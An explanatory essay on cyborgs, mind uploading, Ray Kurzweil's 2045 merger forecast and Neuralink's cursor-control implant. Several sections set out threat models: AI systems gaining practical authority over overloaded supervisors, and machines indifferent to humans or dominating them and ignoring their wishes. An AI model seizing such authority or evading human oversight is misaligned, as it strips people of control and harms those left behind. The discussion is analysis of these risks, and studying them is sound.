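# Cyborgs, Merging with AI, and Whether Machine Minds Would Rule Over Biological Humans

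## What a cyborg is, and what it would mean for machines to outrank people

A cyborg is a being that combines a living body with technology joined to it by feedback, so that each responds to the other. A person with a pacemaker that senses and corrects the heartbeat is a modest example. Some engineers, company founders and philosophers expect people to go much further and merge with artificial intelligence, meaning that machines would do part of a person's thinking. Others expect supersession, in which machine minds would take over the leading role from humans, whether or not anyone had merged with them. In either case, biological humans, meaning people whose thinking still happened in an unmodified brain, might not be in charge afterwards.

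### Where the word comes from

The word "cyborg" dates from *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), by Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline, two researchers at Rockland State Hospital in New York State. They proposed altering astronauts for space travel because they thought it was dangerous to rely on a bubble of Earth's air to keep an astronaut alive. They compared this to a fish taking a little water along to live on land.

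Their plan relied on control loops. In one, a sensor would measure the astronaut's blood pressure, a controller would compare it with a value suited to space, and an implanted pump would release a dose of a drug based on the difference. The pump already existed, and a photograph in the paper shows a 220-gram rat with one under its skin. Other ideas were further off, such as a fuel cell that would break down carbon dioxide and make breathing unnecessary.

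All this machinery would run without the astronaut's attention. Clynes and Kline wrote that someone who had to keep checking on equipment to stay alive would become "a slave to the machine", whereas the cyborg would be free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". The devices would maintain the body while the human did the thinking, so the original cyborg was no more intelligent than anyone else. They also worried that an astronaut in the middle of a psychotic episode might refuse medication, and suggested letting a crewmate or controllers on Earth trigger the pump remotely, which would give other people control over a device inside the astronaut's body.

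Clynes later used the term much more broadly. *Cyborgs in the NYTimes* (1997), Carder-Russell's repost of a New York Times column, reports that Clynes would count even a person riding a bicycle as a cyborg, because rider and machine work so closely together. He also imagined a series of successors, the last of which, Cyborg V, involved separating the mind from the body.

### Three meanings in use

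The narrowest current meaning of "cyborg" requires a link to the nervous system. Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters* called Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics who had wired the nerves of his forearm to a computer in 2002, a "self-styled cyborg". In *Transhumanism*, Warwick (2016) prefers the word "transhuman" and explains why the link to the nerves matters. A person wearing glasses remains an autonomous human being even if the glasses contain a computer, but connecting a person's nervous system to a networked computer exposes that autonomy to interference.

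In *Natural Born Cyborgs?* (2000), the cognitive scientist Andy Clark argues that everyone who thinks with the help of tools is a cyborg. He counted himself as one, though he had no implants and did not even wear glasses. The brain, he argues, is good at completing patterns but poor at long chains of logic. To multiply 667 by 999, a person takes pen and paper, multiplies 9 by 7, writes down the result, multiplies 9 by 6, and so on, turning a problem too big for the brain into a series of small ones. Since the brain and the paper solve the problem together, Clark regards both as parts of the system that thinks. He expects the line between tool and user to become less clear once tools also adapt to the user. Clark returned to the idea in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), where he calls building hybrid thinking systems "our basic nature".

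Warwick replies that people may already be digitally enhanced in Clark's sense, but their morals have mostly stayed the same because moral decisions still happen in a human brain. That would no longer be true if the brain itself were part machine. Clark's usage is also impractical because if everyone who can write is a cyborg, the word doesn't distinguish people who merge with AI from people who decline to. It is still a useful check on the assumption that a merger has to begin with surgery.

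James Lovelock, the originator of the Gaia hypothesis, gave the word another meaning. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), a book extract published in Nautilus, cyborgs are wholly electronic beings that will design and build themselves out of existing AI systems. He credited Clynes and Kline with the idea of an organism "made of engineered materials", but they described a living astronaut with devices added. The forecast "Cyborgs will run the world" therefore means rule by altered people in Warwick's usage, but in Lovelock's it means that electronic beings will supersede people.

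### Routes to a merger, and the route that bypasses it

The least invasive way to merge with AI is to use it so constantly that it does some of one's thinking. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, gave 244 consultants a business problem and access to the language model GPT-4, then analysed nearly 5,000 of their exchanges with it. They classed 60% of the consultants as "cyborgs", who used the model in every subtask and challenged its output. Another 14%, the "centaurs", used it for selected subtasks and kept control of the overall job. The remaining 27% handed over the entire job and accepted the result with few or no edits. Centaurs reached the right answer most often. Some cyborgs asked the model to check its own work and were persuaded when it confidently defended a wrong answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the accuracy ranking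 may not hold for newer ones, and a better model would, if anything, make handing over the whole job more tempting.

A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the nervous system, sends signals into it, or both. Warwick describes paralysed people who used an implanted array of tiny electrodes to move a cursor on a screen and operate a robot arm.

Two more radical routes would do away with the biological brain. The first is step-by-step replacement, and *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes how it might work. A microscopic robot would attach itself to one neuron, learn to reproduce its behaviour and connections, take its place, and move on to the next until no original neurons were left. The second is mind uploading in the usual sense, which means copying a brain's workings into software so that the software continues that mind. In the version that Chalmers says many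 people expect first, technicians would freeze a brain, examine it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) surveys the research uploading would draw on, from recording brain activity to mapping brain structure and building the models.

Chalmers splits the question of whether the person would survive into two, the first being whether they would stay conscious. He supposes that each artificial neuron does exactly what the old one did, so that behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared during the process, either it vanished when a single tiny component was replaced, which is hard to believe, or it faded while the patient sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that consciousness stays throughout. The argument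 depends on a computer being able to imitate neurons perfectly, and anyone who thinks consciousness is essentially biological will reject the conclusion.

Chalmers also asks whether an uploaded person would be the same person as the original. If a scan leaves the original brain intact, two conscious beings exist afterwards, and it seems natural to say that the one with the old body is the original person and the other is a copy. It is then unclear why destroying the old body would make the copy the original person. One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely continuous with them, though that makes survival depend on what happens to somebody else. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would still hesitate before undergoing the procedure.

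These doubts affect whether people could keep up with machines, because Chalmers also thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. If he is right, the methods that most clearly preserve the person also keep the biological core that limits their speed and capacity.

Machines could supersede people without merging with them, because developers could build machine minds that outdo unaltered humans at nearly everything. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes AI that starts from humans, through emulation or enhancement, from AI that engineers design without a human original. He considers it entirely possible that the designed kind will pass human level first. Either kind could lead to a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain.

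Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go far beyond present human limits, includes both prospects. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, traces the name to a 1957 essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, who wanted humanity to transcend itself through "techniques of spiritual development". Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher who promoted freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, tied the idea to technology in the 1960s and 1970s. A movement formed in California in the 1980s, and in 1998 the philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Farman finds an unresolved split in transhumanism between the project of enhancing humans and the expectation that machine intelligence will make them obsolete. Transhumanists call a being "posthuman" if it has changed so much that it is no longer clearly human. *The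 Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) places uploading and neuron replacement among the later stages of becoming posthuman.

### Intelligence and authority

Greater intelligence does not by itself put anyone in charge. An accountant understands the tax code far better than the client, but the client still decides what to sign.

Authority also takes two forms, which different parties can hold. Formal authority is a recognised right to make binding decisions, such as one that comes with an office or a vote. A doctoral thesis jury has formal authority because it can refuse the degree. Practical authority is having one's decisions followed, whether or not any law grants the right to make them. A driver who follows every direction from a navigation app has given it practical authority over the route, although the driver may overrule it at any junction.

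*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), models how one person can hold formal authority while another has practical authority, which the paper calls "real authority". It observes that thesis examiners who wait for the finished document before getting involved usually end up having to accept it, because they know less than the student. In the model, a boss has the right to choose a project. She has probability *E* of learning what the possible projects would yield, and her subordinate has probability *e*. If she knows, she picks her own favourite. If only he knows, she does best to approve his proposal, since choosing blind could turn out worse. If neither knows, they do nothing. The subordinate therefore gets his way in (1 − *E*) × *e* of cases. If the boss learns the facts 10% of the time and the subordinate 90% of the time,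 he decides in 81% of cases and she decides in 10%, even though she has all the formal authority.

What this costs her depends on how well their aims match. Let *B* be her profit from the project she would like best, and α the fraction of *B* she can expect from the project he would like best. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her expected profit is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

With α at 0.9, the boss in the example gets about 83% of *B*. With α at 0.2 she gets about 26%, even though he makes exactly as many of the decisions as before. (In the full model both of them choose how hard to look for information, and a boss with a low α has more reason to look.)

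Aghion and Tirole's model does not require the subordinate to be human. An AI system that knew much more than its supervisors could gain practical authority in the same way, even if the law stayed the same and the system did not seek power. In the model, subordinates gain real authority when their bosses are overloaded or decisions are urgent, and both conditions are likely to be common in organisations that adopt AI to save time. The consultants who passed on GPT-4's work almost unedited had formal control of the task but exercised little of it.

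### How interests come to conflict

Two parties have opposed interests when one getting what it wants leaves the other worse off. A low α is a mild case of this. Harm between humans and machine minds, or between biological and merged humans, could arise in three ways.

Chalmers points out that humans and AI systems with physical bodies may compete for space and energy. This could happen without any ill will. He also warns that if designers made a machine love the same things humans do, it might compete with humans for those things.

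Another is indifference. The owners of a factory that warms a river can kill the fish without wanting them dead or even thinking about them. Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run if a powerful AI valued scientific progress and was neutral on human existence.

The third is deliberate domination, in which one party sets out to control the other. Science fiction usually depicts this kind, but Chalmers mentions the subjugation of humans only in passing. It also requires the most assumptions, because the machine or the merged human would have to want control over people, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

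Each of these problems needs a different remedy. More energy or separate territory would ease rivalry but do nothing about a wish to dominate, while curing indifference requires making the system care about humans. Chalmers cites a different approach from the economist Robin Hanson, who holds that it matters more for AI systems to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers worries that a much more powerful system would have little incentive to obey human laws, and that its own laws might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants. That objection seems right for a system strong enough to ignore the courts, but it has less force while machines still depend on people for electricity and repairs.

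### The position at the end of 2026

AI built from scratch is well ahead of anything that starts from a human brain. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published the solution that month. AI has also become good at persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

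Merging appeals to some people as a way to keep up with machines, and Chalmers gives a reason to think it would also be safer. Emulated or enhanced humans would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from. He adds that an ordinary wish for self-preservation might lead emulations to value emulations more highly than other people do. So each forecast, experiment, company and law raises two questions. Can a merged human keep pace with entirely machine minds? And when interests conflict, would either merged humans or the machines side with the people who stayed biological?

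## Ray Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with AI by 2045

### Moravec's operation

In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children*, which describes an imaginary operation for moving a patient's mind from the brain into a computer. He hoped somebody would develop the procedure, because he expected machines to overtake people at everything and did not want to miss what came next. In *After Life*, a shorter version of the book's argument, Moravec (1989) complained that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly" at machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby talk.

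He ruled out less drastic options. Brains improved by genetic engineering would still run on neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second. Moving a brain into a robot body would not make the patient any cleverer.

In Moravec's operation, a robot surgeon numbs the patient's skull, opens it, and rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. The patient is awake throughout. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, mapping the chemistry and recording the pulses that pass between neurons. The surgeon then writes a program that imitates this layer of tissue and runs it on a computer beside the patient. The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

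The patient then tries it out by pressing a button. While the button is down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the normal signals and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. The patient should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent. The layer no longer has any effect, so the surgeon cuts it away and starts on the one below. Eventually the skull is empty. When the surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and the computer gets a new one. The patient can now turn up a speed control to think a thousand times faster, or store backup copies in case of accidents.

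Moravec used the retina to estimate when computers would be powerful enough. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each updated ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce each update, so matching the retina takes at least a billion instructions per second. He estimated that the whole brain requires about 10,000 times as much computation, or 10 trillion instructions per second. Since the cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, he expected supercomputers to reach this level around 2010 and personal computers to reach it in the late 2020s.

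In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec also offered a gentler method. A surgeon would cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain, and wire both ends to a computer. At first the computer would only relay signals between the halves and learn from them. Later it would add its own messages, and as the brain failed with age, it would take over the lost functions. This is much closer to what Ray Kurzweil expects.

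### Adding to the brain instead of emptying it

Kurzweil is an inventor who became a director of engineering at Google. He expects people to keep their brains but add so much machinery that the biological part hardly matters. In Fortune's interview *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he predicted that in the 2030s people would put computerised devices the size of blood cells into their bloodstreams. These would travel to the brain and connect it to the cloud, which is made up of large banks of remote computers. He estimates that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 300 million units for recognising patterns, and the cloud would supply more. In The Irish Times' *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss*, he compared this to a smartphone, which already gets most of its computing power from distant computers.

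He expects the machine part to win out because it grows and the brain does not. Suppose the machine part starts with a fraction *r* of the brain's capacity and doubles every year, which is the rate Kurzweil assumes. After *t* years its share of the person's total capacity is

*r*2^*t* / (1 + *r*2^*t*).

If *r* is one thousandth, the machine part matches the brain after ten years and makes up 99.9% of the total after twenty.

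The formula measures computing capacity, which is not the same as thinking. An office worker's laptop can do far more calculations per second than the worker can, but few people would say the laptop does most of the worker's thinking. How much the extra capacity would help depends on how fast the brain can exchange information with it, the problem Elon Musk's company Neuralink set out to solve.

The devices have never been more than a sketch. In the Fortune interview they are the size of blood cells. Noema's *In The 2030s, Nanobots In Our Brains Will Make Us ‘Godlike’* describes them as robots made from strands of DNA, and PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes Kurzweil calling them "robots the size of molecules". A blood cell is roughly ten thousand times as wide as a small molecule, so these descriptions can't all fit the same machine.

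### The dates

Kurzweil (1999), in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, predicted what the world would be like at several dates. By 2029, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of about 1,000 human brains, and machines would be producing significant new knowledge with little or no human help. Engineers would have perfected a high-bandwidth connection to the brain. Implants for perception, memory and reasoning would be coming onto the market, but people would still have to study because nobody could download knowledge into a brain. By 2099, humans who existed as software would vastly outnumber those who still used neurons.

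Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, predicted an earlier merger. He expected good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and computers that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. In this test, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell the computer from a human. In his questions and answers on the book, Kurzweil said that the non-biological part of people's intelligence would predominate in the 2030s. He set the "Singularity" at 2045 and expected the non-biological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

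Kurzweil has explained the Singularity in two ways. In the questions and answers, it comes when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced people to follow. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, it comes when the non-biological part of human intelligence predominates. Only the second definition requires people to merge with AI, because machines could advance too fast for unenhanced people to follow even if nobody had a device in their brain.

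*The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024) keeps both of Kurzweil's main dates, human-level AI by 2029 and the merger by 2045. He now speaks of a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045, which twenty annual doublings would produce. He allows that the best humans may stay ahead for a few more years at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

### What happens to people who stay biological

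Much of the 1999 forecast is written as conversations between Kurzweil and Molly, an invented woman who reports from each date. In 2029 the law still requires a human to be responsible for every decision. Molly holds the patent on something that George, her AI companion, invented, because he has no legal standing. A machine magistrate is about to hear her lawsuit over the patent. Officially these magistrates are agents of a human judge, but they make most of the decisions because the cases are too complicated and would otherwise take too long. The judge has formal authority, but the machines have practical authority for the reason Aghion and Tirole identified, which is that the boss is overloaded.

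By 2099 Molly is software, and she calls people like Kurzweil "MOSHs", or "mostly original substrate humans", where the substrate is the material a mind runs on. "Grandfather legislation" protects MOSHs and requires everyone else to respect them, but humans without implants can't take a meaningful part in conversations with those who have them. Molly says that anyone doing serious work has crossed over to software. She is composing a symphony at frequencies a MOSH can't hear. When Kurzweil suggests that she play simpler music for MOSHs, she finds the idea interesting but says MOSHs are hard to find.

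The authorities in 2099 have also stopped counting people and measure computation instead. Molly puts the total at about 10^55 calculations per second, and Kurzweil puts his own brain at about 10^16. Ten billion brains like his would make up one part in 10^29 of the total, so biological humans would have almost no political weight if it were proportional to computation.

A review in *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*, on John Walker's website Fourmilab, calls this view of the human prospect "more disturbing (verging on creepy)" than a singularity. Kurzweil addressed the worry in a 2005 book, writing that machine minds would seem to biological people like devoted servants and that looking after those people would take only a trivial part of the machines' intellectual power. In a dialogue in the book, Molly replies that she would be a "revered pet". Kurzweil's character compares preserving biological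 humans to the effort to save the rain forest, and Molly points out that this effort is going badly.

Kurzweil is optimistic because preserving biological life would take few resources. The entire biosphere, he says, contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. That is a fair answer to the fear that people and machines would compete for resources, at least once the machines can use the rest of the solar system. It is a much weaker answer to the fear that machines would be indifferent to people, since the small amount of resources needed matters only if the machines want to preserve biological life. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher who also expects vastly superior machines, thinks humans will go to war over whether to build them.

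### The record at the end of 2026

Kurzweil's forecast combines a prediction about AI with a prediction about devices in the brain, and the two have fared very differently.

| Forecast | Source | Due | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer reaches 10^16 calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for the brain | Kurzweil | About 2010 | A Japanese machine got there in 2011 |
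| Machines produce significant new knowledge with little or no human help | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 2029 | Came true early |
| Computers pass the Turing test | Kurzweil | End of the 2020s | Language models pass short versions |
| Scientists have effective models of the whole brain | Kurzweil | Mid-2020s | Missed |
| Engineers perfect a high-bandwidth link to the brain | *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 2029 | A long way off |
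| Tiny devices connect the neocortex to the cloud | Fortune | 2030s | Not yet due, and no human has one |

Kurzweil's AI prediction looks very good. OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem three years before 2029, which counts against anyone who doubted in 1999 that machines would be making discoveries by then. People can still argue about whether such systems are "human-level", since Kurzweil's standard was a demanding Turing test with skilled judges and long conversations. But he named 2029 early, kept to it for decades, and will probably be close or slightly too cautious.

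Kurzweil was wrong about how AI would be developed. He expected engineers to scan the brain, work out the methods each region uses, and build machines on the same principles. Instead, AI companies trained large neural networks on enormous quantities of text and other data, without a map of the brain. The research Kurzweil expected would also have taught engineers how to read a brain and connect to it. Companies built AI without that knowledge, which is a large part of why the devices for connecting brains to computers are so far behind.

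Today's brain implants do nothing like what Kurzweil described for 2029, and three years is not enough time for them to catch up. They are electrodes that surgeons place in or on the brain, mostly for a small number of people with paralysis or other serious conditions.

Kurzweil had expected medicine to speed up the way computing had, because he thought everything of importance would turn into information technology. His example was the cost of reading one base pair, a single unit of the DNA code, which fell from ten dollars in 1990 to about a penny in 2005. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing data with insight. Biologists may collect data exponentially faster, he argued, but their understanding grows at a much steadier pace. Linden also thought the spaces inside the brain were too small for nanobots to move around in. A more mundane obstacle is that a company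 that puts devices into healthy brains has to show that they are still safe years later, whereas a software company can fix a faulty program the day after releasing it.

None of this refutes the 2045 date. Nineteen years is a long time, especially if AI systems do much of the research. But the success of Kurzweil's AI forecast should not lend much credibility to the rest of his predictions, because it is evidence that he was right about computing, while the merger depends mainly on neuroscience and surgery.

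### If AI arrives long before the merger

Even on Kurzweil's own schedule, machines reach human level in 2029, some years before brains connect to the cloud. If the devices that connect them are delayed until the 2050s, the gap grows to more than two decades. If machines doubled in power every year, they would become about a thousand times more powerful in ten years and a million times more powerful in twenty.

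During that time, people could not rely on merging to keep control of AI. Humans with ordinary brains would have to supervise the machines or make them trustworthy in some other way. Merging would come too late to help if they failed, and if they succeeded, people would have much less need to merge for safety, though they might still want to for other reasons.

The machines would probably also design the devices that connect to people's brains. That could shorten the gap, and it is the best argument that Kurzweil's date might hold. But people would be relying on a system they could no longer check, so they would already have to believe that the AI was on their side.

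Machine minds would seem to gain little from merging with people. By Kurzweil's figures, connections in the brain perform about 200 operations per second, at least a million times slower than electronics, so attaching a brain to a complete machine mind would add very little capacity. A human who merged late could rent the same hardware as everyone else, but their brain would be a slow addition to a system that already worked without it. The merger would then happen because the machines, or whoever controlled them, wanted people to benefit.

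Kurzweil rejects the idea that humans and AI are two sides. "It is not an alien invasion of AI from Mars," he told the audience in the talk that The Irish Times reported, and he had written earlier that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". He is partly right, since people build AI systems and train them on what people have written. But calling the machines human would not help people with biological brains if machines took every important decision and ignored those people's wishes. Asked what would protect people from a "pathological" AI, Kurzweil answered that it would have to be a more intelligent AI, and that history shows the more technologically advanced civilisation prevails. By that reasoning, if AI surpassed people long before they merged with it, the machines would prevail.

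### Would it still be the same person?

Moravec and Kurzweil both assume that a person who merges with a machine remains the same person. If they are wrong, merging would not help anyone keep up with machines, because the people who tried it would be replaced by successors who merely remembered being them.

The argument that gradual replacement preserves the person starts with a patient who loses a few neurons and receives working substitutes. This is surely still the same patient. If one replacement preserves the patient, the next should too, so a surgeon could eventually replace the whole brain without reaching a step at which the patient ceased to exist.

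Arguments like this can go wrong. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but removing enough grains does. A defender can answer that each missing grain makes the heap smaller, whereas a perfect substitute leaves the brain working as it did before. This answer holds only if a person consists in how the brain works, not in its particular matter. Moravec accepts this and calls it "pattern identity". He contrasts it with "body identity", the view that a person continues only if the body's matter does. For him, a person is like a written message, which remains one message however many copies of it exist.

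One person can't easily be in two places. Moravec imagines a machine that scans a traveller, takes the body apart, and sends the information to receivers in Paris and Tokyo, each of which builds a duplicate. If the traveller is both the person in Paris and the person in Tokyo, then those two are the same person, yet one may be asleep while the other is having lunch. Moravec replies that there is one person at the moment of copying, and that the duplicates become two people as their experiences diverge. In his view, destroying one of them immediately would kill nobody, but destroying one after a year would be murder. He dismisses the fear that a duplicate might feel in the first moment as left over from an evolutionary past in which nobody had copies, though this may explain the fear without showing that it is mistaken.

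Gradual replacement appears to avoid the problem only because Moravec's surgeon throws the old tissue away, so there is never more than one patient. Suppose an assistant kept every layer alive and put the brain back together in another body. That patient would have the original neurons in their original arrangement and a strong claim to be the person who went into surgery. It would be odd if the patient in the computer survived only because nobody had kept the tissue. Thomas Hobbes raised the same puzzle about a ship whose owner replaces every plank while somebody else saves the old planks and rebuilds the ship from them.

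Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who wrote about personal identity in the 1980s, offered a better answer than Moravec's. He argued that what matters in survival is that somebody in the future has the right sort of connection to one's present memories, intentions and character, rather than identity, and that two people could both have this connection. Someone who agrees can regard a merger as roughly as good as ordinary survival without claiming that two people are the same person.

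In 1999, Kurzweil had his fictional character Molly respond to the objection that a scanned mind is only a copy of the original person. She says that she clearly remembers her life before, during and after the decade in which she was scanned, and that her contemporaries settled the question at least twenty years ago. When he presses her on what would follow if somebody secretly kept a copy, she tells him he wouldn't understand. Her memories don't answer the objection, because a copy would have the same memories and be equally sure.

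The philosopher Susan Schneider, who discusses these proposals in *Artificial You* (2019), raises a different problem for the pattern view, which is that enhancement is meant to change the pattern. A person who gains new senses, a vastly larger memory and a thousandfold increase in speed may no longer have the pattern that was supposed to guarantee survival, and nobody has said how much change is too much. Moravec's forecast makes this problem worse. He expects people to trade memories until each of them remembers mostly other people's experiences, and he concedes that the idea of "you" will become fuzzy. By 2099 Molly has merged with George, and she admits that his was by far the bigger mind. People also change a great deal between the ages of five and fifty, but they do so slowly and mostly through their own experiences, so comparing enhancement to ordinary change is a better defense of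 modest additions than of the millionfold gain Kurzweil has in mind.

Schneider also doubts that anyone yet knows whether a mind could be conscious in a different material. She recommends waiting for evidence and suggests a test in which doctors would temporarily substitute a chip for a small part of the brain that supports consciousness, then ask the patient whether any of their experience had disappeared. Moravec's button works in much the same way, but if the program sends exactly the right signals to the rest of the brain, the patient will report that nothing has changed, whether or not something has.

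The main reply is Chalmers's argument that consciousness would persist throughout a gradual replacement of the brain's parts. But he assumes that the substitutes behave exactly like the originals, and Schneider points out that the devices companies build may not. Moravec's surgeon stops when the match is "nearly perfect", and a company making a commercial product might stop much earlier.

Kurzweil's route postpones most of these problems. Someone with a healthy brain and a link to the cloud still has all their own neurons, so there is little reason to doubt that they are conscious or the same person. Those doubts return when the brain dies and the machine part, which by then does 99.9% of the thinking, keeps running.

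## Neuralink and the argument that a faster link would keep people relevant

Kurzweil expects the machine part of a person's mind to outgrow the brain, but extra computing power is of little use to someone who can't exchange information with it quickly. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 to speed up that exchange. The company makes a brain implant that lets paralysed people control computers. Musk said in 2018 that its long-term purpose was "to create a high-bandwidth interface to the brain" so that people could be "symbiotic with AI". Bandwidth here means the number of bits that pass through a channel each second, and a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) quote Musk's remark and argue that he has misunderstood what makes people slow.

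### Musk's argument

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. People already extend their minds with phones and computers, which remember and calculate for them.
2. What holds this combination back is the link between brain and device, because people type and speak slowly.
3. A brain implant could make the link many times faster.
4. People with implants could therefore keep up with AI.

Musk's argument starts from a view close to Clark's, that anyone who thinks with tools is already a cyborg. Musk has often described the computer as a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system, which handles emotion, and the cortex, which handles planning and reasoning. He still planned to enhance people's abilities in January 2026, when, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability, Teases Blindsight Augment*, he said that implants would eventually go beyond correcting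 problems and start "augmenting intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically".

Neuralink's trials have begun to show whether an implant can outperform fingers, which is an engineering question. But no improvement in the implant can show whether fingers are what slows people down, because that is a question about the brain.

### From electrodes to a moving cursor

Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive the implant, had been paralysed from the neck down since an accident at a lake in 2016. Vance's *The Merge* describes the operation, which took place in Phoenix in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed very fine threads into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement. The threads carry 1,024 electrodes and are attached to a device about the size of a quarter, which sits in the hole in the skull.

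Neurons communicate in brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode close to a neuron picks up its spikes, a chip in the implant detects them, and a radio sends the results to a computer or phone. Software there counts the spikes at each electrode over a fraction of a second and uses the counts to work out which way the user is trying to move.

The software first has to learn what the counts mean for this particular person. During calibration the user tries to move a hand towards targets on a screen while the software records the spikes. One neuron might fire twenty times a second when the user tries to move right and five times a second for left, while its neighbour responds mostly to up and down. A single neuron is unreliable, but a weighted sum over many of them gives a good estimate. In the simplest kind of decoder,

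horizontal speed = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ,

where *c* is the spike count at each electrode and *w* is a weight learned during calibration. A similar sum gives the vertical speed, and a separate calculation detects an attempt to click. The user watches the cursor and corrects it, so the feedback comes through the eyes. This implant only reads from the brain and doesn't write to it.

Neuralink's software decodes attempted movements, not thoughts in general, so the product's name, Telepathy, oversells it. In practice, the implant gave Arbaugh a cursor, which he can use to open the same chat window as everybody else. Vance, however, writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" while other people used chat windows.

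Most of what the implant records never reaches the screen. When Neuralink challenged programmers to compress its data in 2024, it said that the electrodes produced about 200 million bits per second and that the radio could send about one million. The user's choices amount to roughly ten. This is less wasteful than it sounds. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, compares it to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate even though the plate itself is only a few characters long. (Matt Angle runs Paradromics, one of Neuralink's competitors.)

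### Who has the implant and what they do with it

Neuralink had three recipients a year after Arbaugh's operation and 21 by January 2026. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that it had more than 30 by November 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration gave the company permission to begin a pivotal trial called LINK. Companies rely on the results of pivotal trials when they apply to sell a device. Neuralink hasn't said how many people will take part or how long the trial will last, and the implant remains experimental.

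Recipients use the implant a great deal. The first three averaged 6.5 hours a day without help from Neuralink's staff, according to the company's figure in The Debrief's *Neuralink's First Human Trials Mark One Year of Control Through Telepathy*. Before the operation, Arbaugh controlled a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth. With the implant, he can browse the web, send messages and play chess. Bradford Smith, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, types with his implant. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a participant named Nick has fed himself by using his implant to control a robotic arm.

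All of these results restore abilities that injury or disease took away, and none gives recipients an ability that able-bodied people lack. Musk's argument requires more than restoring lost abilities, and cursor speed is the only measurement on which recipients compete with able-bodied people.

### Scoring a cursor in bits per second

Neuralink tests cursor control with a game in which one square of a grid lights up, the player clicks on it, and another lights up somewhere else. The usual formula for the score is

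rate = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct − incorrect selections) / time,

where *N* is the number of squares. The logarithm counts yes-or-no questions. Picking one item out of eight takes three of them, because each answer can halve the possibilities. The formula comes from research on typing with on-screen keyboards, which explains its two odd features. One key on such a keyboard deletes mistakes and adds nothing to the message, so researchers leave it out of *N*. They subtract wrong selections because every error forces the user to spend another selection on deleting it.

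Suppose a grid has 900 squares, 30 on each side, and in 60 seconds the player makes 51 correct selections and 2 wrong ones, for a net of 49. Since log₂(899) is about 9.81, the rate is 9.81 × 49 / 60, or about 8 bits per second. Dividing the same grid into twice as many squares adds only one bit to each selection and makes the squares harder to hit.

Scores have risen quickly. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant* reports that three participants in a 2017 Stanford trial of an earlier device reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. Arbaugh reached about 8 in 2024, then 9.51 at 133 days after surgery. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* adds that only 15% of his electrodes were working by then. Many of the threads had slipped out of the brain tissue, and Neuralink had rewritten the software to make better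 use of the rest. Around 150 electrodes brought him close to the speed of a computer mouse, so a shortage of electrodes was probably not the main limit on his score.

Neuralink reported in its January 2026 update that able-bodied mouse users score 8 to 10 bits per second and that several participants had exceeded that range. Nick passed 10 in his first week. So a few paralysed people now do slightly better at this game than a typical able-bodied person with a mouse, which is remarkable for a device that had been in human trials for only two years. But the comparison is Neuralink's own, and a practised video-game player would score higher than a typical mouse user.

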